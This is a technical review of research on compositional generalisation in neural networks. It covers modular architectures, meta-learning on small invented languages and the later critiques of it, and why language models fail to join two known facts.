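The best results came from networks with a separate subnetwork for each property, which beat the strongest family of ordinary networks by 21 points on average. But these subnetworks increase the number of weights by 300 to 600 per cent. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore designed Attribute Invariant Networks, which have a separate first layer and final classifier for each property but share everything in between. When the network gets a colour wrong, training adjusts the first layer for colour and the shared layers, but not the first layer for shape. This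 design increases the number of weights by only 6 to 16 per cent.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in the hardest combination test for which the network named every property correctly, on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate subnetworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 42 | 54 | 71 |
| I-RAVEN | 11 | 66 | 76 |
| Cars3D | 34 | 44 | 47 |
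| CLEVR | 25 | 54 | 54 |

The new design improved accuracy by an average of 23 points across all six datasets. Even completely separate subnetworks were far from perfect. Each one receives the whole image, so the subnetwork for shape can use colour as a clue if the two are correlated in the training data. Masking prevents this shortcut in text, where the instructions are in different places, but it can't separate colour from shape in an image because they occupy the same pixels.

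Both designs also need the list of properties in advance and a label for each property in every training picture. Camposampiero and colleagues did not test whether the gain would remain if the network had to discover the properties itself.

### Can training divide the work?

When nobody can supply a layout or a list of properties, a common solution is to give the network several network modules and a router, which decides how much each one contributes. If module *m* produces the output *y*ₘ and the router gives it the share *p*ₘ, the final output is

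`y = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + ...`

Ideally, training would lead to specialisation, with each network module handling one rule of the task. It may instead lead to collapse, in which some network modules are hardly ever active and others have to handle several rules. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured both. For *R* equally common rules and *R* network modules, one of their collapse scores is

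`1 − R × (average share of the least active module)`

Suppose there are four rules and four modules. Two modules handle one rule each, a third handles two and the fourth handles none. The score is 1 − 4 × 0 = 1, the worst possible. If all four modules contribute equally to every rule, the score is 0, even though no module has specialised. Mittal and colleagues therefore also measured how far the router was from matching each rule with its own module.

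They trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest tasks, the input was two numbers and a label for the rule, and each rule gave a different weighted sum of the numbers. They compared four designs:

| Design | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| One undivided network | nothing about the division |
| Router that sees the whole input | the number of network modules |
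| Router that sees only the rule label | also which part of the input matters for routing |
| Perfect routing | also the right network module for each rule |

Perfect routing usually gave the best results, especially when there were many rules. Learned routing generally beat the undivided network, but often only by a little, and the undivided network was sometimes better when there were few rules. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew, although specialisation would have helped most when there were many rules. Showing the router only the rule label reduced these problems slightly.

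These experiments test whether training finds specialised modules, but provide less evidence about combining them. Mittal and colleagues tested the models on larger numbers and on sequences of different lengths, but did not deliberately hold out combinations of rules. They also used generic training settings, so better settings might narrow the gap. They suggest penalising uneven use of the modules, among other remedies.

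### How much data a good division can save

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compares networks on tasks where the answer depends on a sum of two simpler functions, one for each input. It reports that a network with a separate path for each input can generalise far beyond the range of its training data. When the target was a bell-shaped curve, which depends on the squares of the inputs, each path learned a quadratic function of its own input.

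The more inputs a task has, the more training examples modules can save. If each of five inputs has ten possible values, there are 100,000 combinations. But if the answer is a sum of five functions, one for each input, a network built with that structure has only 50 values to learn. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) derived a more general result in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*. In their theory, a network without modules needs exponentially more examples as the number of input dimensions grows, while one with the right modules can reach a given error without needing more.

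The theory assumes that the answer is a sum, that each module of the task depends on only a few directions in the input, and that the network behaves like a linear function of its weights. It also describes what a suitable network could achieve, which ordinary training may not reach. On a task made from sums of sine waves, a modular network with random starting weights needed more examples than a non-modular one.

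Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before ordinary training to find the directions that let the network fit the data with the smallest possible weights. They reasoned that fitting the data along the wrong directions would take larger weights. With this step, the modular network needed fewer examples than either the undivided network or the ordinary modular one, and the directions it found were close to the true ones. It was nearly as accurate as a network that started with the true directions. In a harder version of the task, the average test loss was 1.30 for the undivided network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular one and 0.39 for the modular one with the extra step.

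The method also did better at recognising several small photographs at once, including when their categories had not appeared together in training. These results show that a network can learn part of the division without losing the benefit. But the designer still has to know that the answer is a sum, know roughly how many terms it has, and choose a similarity measure that suits the task. In practice, the number of examples needed still grew with the number of dimensions, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks.

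### Blending weights instead of outputs

A hypernetwork generates the weights of another network, whereas a router blends the outputs of network modules. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) describes a simple hypernetwork that stores several sets of weights and blends them according to a list of scores for the current task. The hyperteacher of Redhardt and colleagues produces its tasks in the same way.

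In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) proved that a hypernetwork can recover the modules of a modular teacher network from examples of its tasks, up to a linear transformation, without training on exponentially many module combinations. The proof assumes unlimited data and conditions such as connected support.

"Up to a linear change" means that the student may store mixtures of the teacher's modules. For example, if the teacher has A and B, the student might store A + B and A − B. It can still produce any blend the teacher can. To get 0.5A + B, it takes 0.75 of the first and subtracts 0.25 of the second:

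`0.75(A + B) − 0.25(A − B) = 0.5A + B`

The student therefore does not need a separate store for each of the teacher's modules in order to compose them.

In meta-learning experiments with limited data, Schug and colleagues found that modular networks generalised to new combinations but undivided networks did not. They found the same difference in tasks where a program had to act on new mixtures of preferences or goals. The modular networks were hypernetworks that weren't given the modules in advance, but their design included the rule for combining them. The large ordinary networks of Redhardt and colleagues also learned such tasks, so building in the rule helps when data is limited but isn't required.

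### Building in operations on trees

A designer can also build a few general operations into a network and train it to learn when to use them. *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Differentiable Tree Machine, which turns one tree into another, such as a sentence's grammatical structure into its logical form. The machine uses three operations from the programming language Lisp. CAR returns the left branch of a tree, CDR returns the right branch, and CONS joins two trees under a new node.

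To turn [X Y] into [Y X], for example, it could use three steps:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAR of the input | X |
| 2 | CDR of the input | Y |
| 3 | CONS of Y and X | [Y X] |

The same steps work whether X and Y are single words or long phrases, so a system that learns the steps from short phrases doesn't need to learn anything new to handle longer ones.

Gradient descent can't improve a discrete choice between operations through small changes. The Differentiable Tree Machine avoids this problem by storing trees as tensor product representations, with positions in the tree as the roles. The operation CAR, which extracts the left branch, then becomes a fixed matrix that moves the words on that branch to their new positions and removes the rest.

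*Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024) describes how, at each step, the system carries out all three operations and adds up the results, weighted by, say, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The operations' inputs are weighted sums of all the trees so far. A transformer sets the weights, which training can adjust gradually. The system runs for a preset number of steps, between 12 and 28.

The system got every new combination right on artificial tasks that translate between sentences and logical forms. The transformers and LSTMs that Soulos and colleagues compared it with scored below 30 per cent. Two of those networks were designed for trees, so tree-shaped data alone did not explain the system's success.

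The Differentiable Tree Machine needs tree-shaped inputs and outputs, and tasks that the three operations can solve in the preset number of steps. But it learns the order of the operations, which is the hardest part to supply by hand. A successor described in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) uses far less memory and can also work with plain sequences. It found general solutions to some tasks but failed to generalise on others. A transformer still selects its operations, and nothing forces it to select them in a way that generalises.

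### Learning a library of programs

In DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, modules are pieces of program code. The system starts with a few basic functions and a set of tasks, each defined by examples such as input lists and the correct output lists. It then repeats three stages:

1. It searches for short programs that solve the tasks.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in those programs and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions.
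3. It trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task is likely to need, which speeds up the next search.

New functions can use earlier ones. On tasks with lists of numbers, for instance, the system built a function that finds the *n*th largest number, then used it to write a program that sorts a list.

A library helps because it makes solutions shorter. With 20 basic functions, there are 20⁸, or about 26 billion, sequences of eight calls. If six of those calls form a fragment already in the library, the solution needs only three calls. Counting the fragment as a 21st function, there are just 9,261 sequences of that length. Real programs have more structure than a plain sequence, but shorter ones are still much easier to find.

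Here the gain remains even when the system learns the reusable fragments itself. Ellis and colleagues reported that it solved more new tasks with library learning than without. The system still needs a suitable starting language and a family of related tasks, some of them easy enough to solve before the library has grown. Because the designer also supplies the interpreter that runs the programs, a function works the same way in every program that calls it. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that ordinary networks lack this guarantee.

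## Can a network learn to compose by practising on many small languages?

Researchers can also keep the architecture and change the training tasks. In SCAN, "jump" always means JUMP, so a network can lower its training loss by memorising whole commands. If word meanings keep changing, memorised commands are useless, and the network has to learn to infer meanings from a few examples and combine them. Lake and Baroni (2023) used this idea in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* to develop a training method called meta-learning for compositionality. They concluded that it met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

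A network trained on many small languages did about as well as people on a test with invented words. In later tests, the same network and close copies of it could use new words in familiar patterns but often failed to combine functions they could apply separately.

### One episode

Training consists of episodes, each with its own small language. Four of the words name colours, and three are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours around them. The network gets 14 study examples and then has to answer queries. Here are some study examples from the language in Lake and Baroni's main test, with one possible choice of colours:

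| Study example | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green |

"Fep" gives three copies of the colour before it. "Blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first. "Kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it, and the last example shows that it applies after the other functions.

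"Zup" appears only on its own, like "jump" in the SCAN split. One query might be "wif kiki zup fep". "Zup fep" means three yellows, and "kiki" puts them before the green, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow green.

During practice, a program invents a language and gives the network each query together with all the study examples, as one long input. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more likely. In the next language, "dax" may mean blue or stand for a function, so remembering its old meaning doesn't help. Lake and Baroni used 100,000 such languages, and also trained the network to reproduce the outputs of the study examples.

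The weights stay fixed at test time, so the network has to work out the new language from the study examples in its input, much as a large language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. It is an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights. When Lake and Baroni trained the same design on only the 14 study examples, without the practice languages, it got every query wrong in all ten runs.

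### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni tested 25 people on the same language, with the words and colours shuffled for each person. People learned the functions one at a time and could look at the study examples while answering. The best of the trained networks got every query right when it gave its most probable answer. To compare its mistakes with people's, Lake and Baroni also drew answers at random according to the probabilities it assigned. The figures are percentages:

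| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Correct answers longer than any in the study examples | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Errors that give one colour for each word | 24.4 | 56.3 |
| Errors with "kiki" that keep the colours in the order of the words | 23.3 | 13.8 |

Much of the network's similarity to people comes from its training. In about a fifth of the practice queries, Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with one containing a typical human mistake, and they chose this share to match people's accuracy. A hand-written program that was given the rules and made the same kinds of mistakes predicted people's answers about as well as the network did.

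In a second task, 29 people guessed the outputs of seven instructions without seeing any examples. Here the network, after training on some people's guesses, predicted other people's better than the hand-written program did. This is good evidence that the method can model human habits, but the networks' correct answers are more relevant to whether a network can learn to compose.

### Results on SCAN and COGS

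For SCAN, Lake and Baroni made new languages by shuffling the meanings of six words, including the four verbs. In one episode "jump" might mean RUN, and in the next LTURN. For COGS they shuffled nouns, names and some verbs. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" split | 0.7 | 99.8 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9 | 100.0 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.0 | 99.9 |
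| COGS, lexical cases | 93.9 | 99.1 |
| SCAN, length split | not given | 0 |
| COGS, structural cases | not given | 0 |

Shuffling solves the "jump" split because the network sees "jump" in every kind of command, with changing meanings. Lake and Baroni's choice of which words to shuffle also shows the network which words behave alike, information that the original training set lacked. Moisio and colleagues later got a similar effect by adding invented verbs. Shuffling words does not vary sentence structure or length, and the method failed completely on the tests of both.

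Lake and Baroni acknowledged that, although an episode's queries can differ from its study examples, the episode as a whole has to resemble those the network practised on. They did not expect meta-learning alone to let a standard network handle episodes that don't.

### New queries in the same language

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) kept Lake and Baroni's test language and study examples but changed the queries. They used a version of the network that had practised only on correct answers, so its errors cannot come from imitating human mistakes.

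The network could interpret "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep" but often failed on "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", which differs only in its first word. The correct answer to the second is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red. Across all the ways of assigning words to colours, it got 46 per cent right. Another 24 per cent of its answers fit a different grouping of the words, in which "kiki" applies before "blicket".

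Accuracy also depended on the colour of the word that appeared only on its own, although the rules treat all colours alike. It was 62 per cent for green and 16 per cent for yellow. Shuffling the study examples, as Lake had suggested, raised overall accuracy to 64 per cent.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then tried 100 randomly generated queries in this language. The network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 wrong under every assignment. Its perfect score on the original ten queries was therefore a poor guide to how well it had learned the language.

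### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, ran a much larger set of tests. They distinguish three levels of evidence that a network composes:

1. Benchmark evidence is accuracy on new episodes generated in the same way as the practice episodes.
2. Behavioural evidence comes from changing one feature of the queries or rules at a time and checking whether the network still applies the rules.
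3. Grammar-level evidence would be an explicit set of rules, recovered from the network's internal activity, that accounts for its answers.

A network that fails at the second level does not apply rules systematically, but one that succeeds might still lack the rules, because another mechanism could give the same answers. Nobody has yet recovered a whole grammar from a network of this kind, and Willkomm and colleagues tested only the first two levels. They used their own copies of the transformer and of an earlier LSTM version, and three transformers that Lake and Baroni had released.

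### What the benchmark leaves out

The copied transformer got 95.2 per cent of the 2,000 benchmark queries right, and the LSTM 87.8 per cent, on 200 languages that did not appear during practice. But Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, had already noticed that most of these languages are old ones with the words changed. If "fep" triples a colour in one language and "lug" does so in another, the two rules have the same form. Willkomm and colleagues later counted 178 languages that use three rule forms that had already occurred together during practice, 21 that combine familiar forms in a new way, and only one that contains a new form.

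About three quarters of the benchmark also consists of four easy categories, on which both networks scored above 90 per cent. But the transformer scored only 74 per cent and the LSTM 49 when the outermost function, like "kiki", could take strings of any length on both sides. So the benchmark mainly tests whether the network can attach new words to familiar rules in short queries, which the transformer does well.

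The network can also do badly on one language even when its average accuracy is high. In one of the 200 languages, "gazzer" triples a colour and "fep" doubles it. The only study example with "fep" applies it after "gazzer" and gives six copies. Since "gazzer" alone gives three, "fep" must double them. Woydt and colleagues found that the network often tripled the colour instead, and only 41 per cent of its sampled answers in this language were right.

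### Longer inputs

Practice inputs and outputs had at most eight symbols. Within that range, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent on two-word inputs to 64.5 per cent on eight-word inputs, and the LSTM's fell from 98.5 to 10.5 per cent. Both still reproduced at least 99 per cent of the study examples.

Longer queries might have come from harder languages, so Willkomm and colleagues repeated the test using the same languages and study examples for every query length. The transformer's accuracy still fell, from 92.7 per cent at three words to 67.1 per cent at eight. Some of the difficulty arises even without functions. On strings of eight colour words, where the network only has to write the colours in order, it scored 98.8 per cent when all the words were the same and 64.0 per cent when they were mixed.

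Accuracy also depends on where the function word stands, even when inputs are the same length. Willkomm and colleagues tested a function that, like "kiki", swaps the strings on either side of it. With seven-word inputs, the transformer scored 74 to 78 per cent when one of the strings was a single word, but only 36 to 51 per cent when both were longer. A network that had learned the swap as a general rule should not show such a large difference.

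More study examples could even lower accuracy. A network that had practised with 15 examples scored 88 per cent when given 25 at test, but only 41 per cent when given 40. The extra examples also make the input longer, so the result does not show whether the number of examples or the input length caused the drop. Still, a learner that was inferring rules should benefit from more evidence.

### Rules outside the practice languages

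The practice languages share some fixed features. A function has one or two arguments (the words or strings it applies to), its name comes directly after the first one, and its output uses every argument and contains at least two colours. Willkomm and colleagues changed these features one at a time, with the changed rule still appearing in the study examples. The scores are for the transformer, in per cent:

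| Rule | Example | Study examples reproduced | New queries right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar form, one argument | "dax fep" is red red red | 100 | 94 |
| New pairing of familiar features | "dax fep wif" is a new pattern of seven reds and greens | 100 | 95 |
| Function name first | "fep dax" is red red red | 91 | 45 |
| Three arguments | "dax fep wif lug" is blue red green | 100 | 34 |
| Second argument ignored | "dax fep wif" is red red | 100 | 31 |
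| Output of one colour | "dax fep" is red | 38 | 6 |
| Word for two colours, never shown alone | "dax" is blue yellow | 79 | 0 |

The second row is a control. The network had practised these seven-colour patterns, but only with functions that could take longer strings. It handled the new pairings as well as familiar ones, so novelty alone does not explain its failures, which occurred when a rule broke one of the fixed features of the practice languages.

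In the last row, the network always answered the single word "dax" with one colour. It did so even in the 328 of 1,000 episodes in which it reproduced every study example correctly, including the examples that together imply that "dax" means two colours.

Goodale and Mascarenhas found similar limits with repetition. The functions the network practised on produced between two and eight colours, and it could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. They then trained a new network on functions that never produced exactly four colours. It could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although it had practised with both shorter and longer outputs.

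These results fit a network that places new words into familiar patterns, which the researchers connect with Chang and colleagues' account of swapping fragments. The evidence is indirect, because Willkomm and colleagues did not look inside the network to see how it chose its answers.

### Right on both parts, wrong on the whole

The most important result involves two functions whose forms the network had seen in practice. The function *f* swaps the strings on either side of it, and *g* joins them in their original order. In the table, lower-case letters are colour words and capitals are the matching colours. The study examples show that the last *f* in the long query applies to everything before it.

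| Query | Correct answer | Transformer's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| a f b g c | B C A | 100 |
| b c a f d | D B C A | 98.8 |
| a f b g c f d | D B C A | 0 |

The first query is the inner part of the third, and its answer is B C A. The second query supplies that answer as colour words, leaving only the final swap. The transformer could do both parts almost perfectly but got none of the 5,000 full queries right. In about 80 per cent of cases it reversed the entire string, giving D C B A, as if every function were *f*.

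Willkomm and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The transformer reproduced all the study examples and got every query with three *f*s right, so it could handle that length and number of functions. They also checked every language the generator could produce, and all those consistent with the study examples gave the same answers. The released network that had practised only on correct answers also scored zero.

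The mirror-image case, with *g* on the outside and *f* in the middle, gave nearly the same result. The transformer was perfect on both parts but scored 2.6 per cent on the whole composition. On other three-function mixtures of *f* and *g*, its accuracy ranged from 26 to 99 per cent. It therefore had some ability to combine the two functions, but how well it did so depended heavily on their arrangement.

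The errors almost always had the right colours in the wrong order. For the network that had practised only on correct answers, about 90 per cent of responses to the *fgf* query matched the answer it would have if the functions had a different priority or the words were grouped differently. The network may therefore have learned what each function does but applied it to the wrong part of the query. This is still a failure to compose, because the study examples determine the grouping and the network grouped the shorter queries correctly.

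The LSTM got both parts right in only 7 per cent of cases, so we can learn little from its failure on the full query. The transformers all have the same small design, and it is unknown whether larger networks trained this way would also fail.

### Which failures were expected?

Lake and Baroni had already conceded that the networks fail in two ways. First, they fail on sequences longer than those in training. The transformer and the LSTM almost never produced more than eight symbols, and on nine-word inputs, one word longer than any in training, the transformer's accuracy was only 16.3 per cent. Second, they fail on rules whose form did not appear in training, such as "fep dax".

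Willkomm and colleagues argue that three of their findings go beyond the conceded limit: performance declines with length even inside the practised range, the network handles new pairings differently from rules with one changed feature, and it fails on full queries even when it gets both parts right. The findings on length and full queries clearly do, because every rule and length was within the range of practice. The finding on changed features is less clear, since changing a feature takes a rule outside that range. It makes the conceded limit more precise by showing which kinds of novelty the network can handle.

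The third finding matters most for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. As Woydt and colleagues point out, a training method that reliably produced systematic networks would count against that argument. Meta-learning for compositionality was a candidate, but it produced networks that answer both parts of a query correctly and still get the whole query wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that we do not find gaps like these in minds.

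### From words to pictures

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to pictures on 10-by-10 grids. Each episode has three hidden rules, one based on an object's shape, one on its colour and one on whether a particular second object is present. For example, L-shaped objects might move down one cell, green objects might flip, and objects next to a grey diagonal might grow upwards.

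The study examples include six pictures in which one rule applies and six in which two apply. The queries require all three rules at once. A transformer with 5.7 million weights got 78.3 per cent of the test grids exactly right. It averaged 86.7 per cent across four ways of dividing the data, and scored 88.1 per cent on a version with more kinds of movement, growth and colour change.

General-purpose language models from 2024 and early 2025 scored below 3 per cent. A model with 8 billion weights, already specialised for grid puzzles, scored 0.7 per cent. Further training on the study examples from the test episodes raised its score to 78.2 per cent. The small network needed no change to its weights during testing, but it had already practised on more than 80,000 episodes of the same kind of task.

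The test combinations were new, but only in a limited sense. There are ten ways to choose three of the five transformations. Practice used eight of these combinations and the test used the other two. Each pair of transformations belongs to three of the ten combinations, so every pair must have appeared in at least one practice combination.

The network depended heavily on study examples that combined two rules. When Mondorf and colleagues removed these, average accuracy fell from 86.7 to 21.0 per cent. Removing the examples with one rule lowered it only to 75.3 per cent. The network was therefore much better at extending combinations it had been shown than at building a combination from single rules.

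Willkomm and colleagues take this as a sign that the network depends on practised combinations, as the networks in their own tests did. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the pairs may also contain useful information about how two transformations interact, and accuracy without them varied widely between splits of the data (a standard deviation of 19 points).

### Would wider practice be enough?

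Defenders can reply that the networks failed because their practice was too narrow. Over three quarters of the queries in the current practice set apply at most one function. A broader set could easily include functions named before their arguments, rules with one-colour outputs and many more queries that mix several functions. Irie and Lake (2024) proposed this kind of practice as a general remedy for the classic weaknesses of neural networks in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*.

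Wider practice would probably raise the scores, since variety helped a lot in experiments by Redhardt and colleagues and by Moisio and colleagues. But the kind of variety matters. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made all output lengths from two to eight equally common during practice, instead of favouring short ones, the network struggled to generalise at all. They also point out that GPT-4, which was trained on an enormous variety of text, scored only 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about what broad practice can achieve now.

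Willkomm and colleagues argue that adding the failed combination to practice would give the network one more familiar structure, not the ability to derive such structures from their parts. This is right if each new combination needs its own practice, but wrong if practice on some mixtures of *f* and *g* lets the network handle all the others, including longer ones. Researchers could settle this with the same tests by widening the practice in stages and checking whether the failure disappears or only moves to the next unpractised combination.

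### Would people do better?

Lake and Baroni claimed only that their network was as systematic as people, who got about a fifth of the original queries wrong. Nobody has tested people on the new queries. They may well also find it hard to work out from 14 examples which of two functions applies first. Willkomm and colleagues accept that their results do not refute the claim that the networks make mistakes where people do.

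Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. They expect, for instance, that someone who had seen functions repeat a colour three times and five times would have no difficulty with four. A fair experiment would give people the same study examples as the networks and test them separately on the two parts of a query and on the whole. The most informative results would come from people who get both parts right, because someone who has misunderstood a function will fail on the whole even if they can compose.

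If those people also failed on the whole, the networks would be better models of human behaviour than their critics think. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even a perfect match would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because imitating people's answers does not explain why minds are systematic. But the match would weaken the premise that human minds have no such gaps.

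## Why can a language model know two facts and fail to join them?

Large language models can also answer both parts of a problem correctly and still get the whole problem wrong. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can name Thierry as Zinedine's closest friend and say when Thierry was born, but fails on "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" This is a two-hop question, which requires two facts and does not mention the item that links them, in this case Thierry.

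The task is much easier if the model first writes down who the friend is. Studies of the failure therefore usually require an immediate answer, so that the model has to join the facts inside the network. Researchers call this latent composition.

### Measuring the gap

In 2022 Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick write that Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. The gap is the share of wrong two-hop answers among questions for which the model gets both single facts right.

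Suppose a model knows both facts for 60 questions out of 100 and answers 36 of those 60 correctly. It gets 24 of the 60 wrong, so the gap is 40 per cent. The other 40 questions do not count, because a missing fact would be enough to explain a wrong answer.

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39 per cent in the largest, with 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family it fell from 74 to 49 per cent. Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and the gap was no smaller at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion. But larger models know more facts, so their gap is measured on more questions, probably including more obscure ones, and this may understate their improvement.

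### Right answers without joining

A model can also get a two-hop question right without joining the two facts. In one of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, the model must say where a product's maker has its headquarters. For the Toyota Alphard the answer is the city of Toyota, so repeating the first word of the product's name is enough. In another task, the model must name the capital of the country where a park is located, and a model that always answers "Washington, D.C." will be right about every park in the United States.

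In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) checked for two kinds of shortcut by deleting part of each question. One question is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and the answer is Yoko Ono. If a model also gives her name after "The spouse of the performer is", it may just be naming a famous spouse. If it does so after "The spouse of Imagine is", it may associate her with the song. Removing the questions that failed either check cut the set of 82,020 by 10 to 14 per cent, depending on the model.

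These checks can miss a sentence in the pretraining text that states the joined fact outright, or many passages that mention both facts together, and developers of commercial models rarely disclose that text. Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to join two invented facts but could join an invented fact to a real one. Joining an invented fact to a real one is good evidence that latent composition happens, since no earlier text could have contained the combined answer. The failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret, because a model may process facts learned in fine-tuning differently from facts that appeared many times in its pretraining text.

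### One question, layer by layer

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the model can retrieve a fact only in the layers that store it. This is a problem when it needs the result of one lookup to start the next.

Biran and colleagues studied where the lookups happen in six models. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, a correct answer to the question about "Imagine" would typically develop like this:

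1. The lower layers work on the words up to "Imagine" and retrieve the performer. John Lennon becomes readable from the vector for "Imagine" at about layer 9.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last word of the prompt, "is".
3. Later layers retrieve Lennon's spouse. Yoko Ono becomes readable from the vector for "is" at about layer 14.

The layer numbers are averages over the questions that the model answered correctly and for which the researchers could read the item. They read a vector by inserting it into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents.

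Now suppose that the link from Lennon to Ono is stored only in layers 5 to 8. Those layers have finished before the network has identified the performer as Lennon, so the second lookup fails. The same layers can still complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", because the name is in the input from the start. The model would therefore know both facts but be unable to join them.

If this is right, the middle item should appear at a later layer when the model fails. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 12 on average in failed cases, compared with layer 9 in successful ones. But the difference was small in most of the other models, and in two of the six the middle item appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases.

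An experiment called back-patching gives better evidence. Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. The earlier layers can then process the question again with the middle item already available. In up to 66 per cent of the failed cases, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer, though a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer. The result shows that the model often had what it needed, but a working system would also need a way to choose the layers.

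The account cannot cover every question. Even when the models answered correctly, Biran and colleagues could read the middle item from the end of the first part in only 46 to 75 per cent of cases. Their method may have missed the item in some cases, but models also answer some questions by a direct route, as Khandelwal and Pavlick found with films and their directors' birth years. A model tends to take the direct route when adding one fixed vector to the inputs brings them close to the correct answers. Across tasks, how well this worked accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in how clearly the middle item showed up.

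*Back Attention*, by Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, offers a rival explanation. It traces many of the failures to the final stage, when the model extracts the requested attribute and conflicting signals can make the right answer less likely. Conflicting signals and a middle item that the model finds late could both cause errors, perhaps on different questions.

### Practice that helps only some people

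Karmim and colleagues tested whether practice during pretraining could close the gap. They invented 100,000 people and wrote short biographies giving each person's birthday, birth city, university and other details, including a friend and an enemy. They trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on these biographies. After fine-tuning on single-fact questions, the networks answered at least 97 per cent of those questions correctly but only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions. Networks with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters all failed in this way.

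The researchers then added two-hop practice to the pretraining data, but only for one group of people. The rest, the held-out group, appeared only in their own biographies, and their friends and enemies also belonged to the held-out group. The practice came as ordinary sentences or as bare triples (subject, relation, object), and it either named the middle person or left the name out. Karmim and colleagues tried nine mixtures. After fine-tuning on questions about three quarters of the practised people, a small GPT-2 network gave these results, in per cent:

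| Extra pretraining data | Practised people, two-hop | Held-out people, single facts | Held-out people, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts only, as triples | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Sentences that name the middle person | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Sentences that leave the name out | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Triples that leave the name out | 71 | 40 | 1 |
| All four kinds of two-hop practice | 76 | 82 | 1 |

The second column shows results for people who were included in the practice but left out of the fine-tuning. Practice that always names the middle person does not help on its own, perhaps because the network never has to work out who that person is.

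No mixture helped with the held-out people. Some mixtures also made the network worse at recalling single facts about these people, so forgetting could explain part of the failure with those mixtures. But forgetting cannot be the main cause, because a Llama-style network of similar size recalled 99 per cent of the single facts after practice with nameless triples but scored 1 per cent on the two-hop questions. Two-hop practice did not carry over to three-hop questions, even about people who appeared in the practice.

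Karmim and colleagues conclude that the networks learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way of joining facts. They call exposure during pretraining necessary for latent composition. This is well supported for their small networks, but natural text differs in that it often mentions related facts close together. They leave open whether this could replace deliberate two-hop training.

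### Why the second fact causes the trouble

In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, the held-out people were missing from both halves of the two-hop practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the halves. They trained an eight-layer transformer on a set of invented facts, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. They then tested new pairings:

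| First fact | Second fact | Result after long training |
|---|---|---|
| practised in two-hop questions | practised in two-hop questions | perfect |
| seen only on its own | practised in two-hop questions | clear improvement, but later |
| practised in two-hop questions | seen only on its own | near chance |
| seen only on its own | seen only on its own | near chance |

The network could therefore use a fact as the first step without any two-hop practice on it, but not as the second.

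Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the network answers a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn it into the right output word. In a two-hop question, layer 5 holds the middle item, and the upper layers have to look up a fact about it. They have learned to do this only for facts that appeared as the second step of two-hop questions during training.

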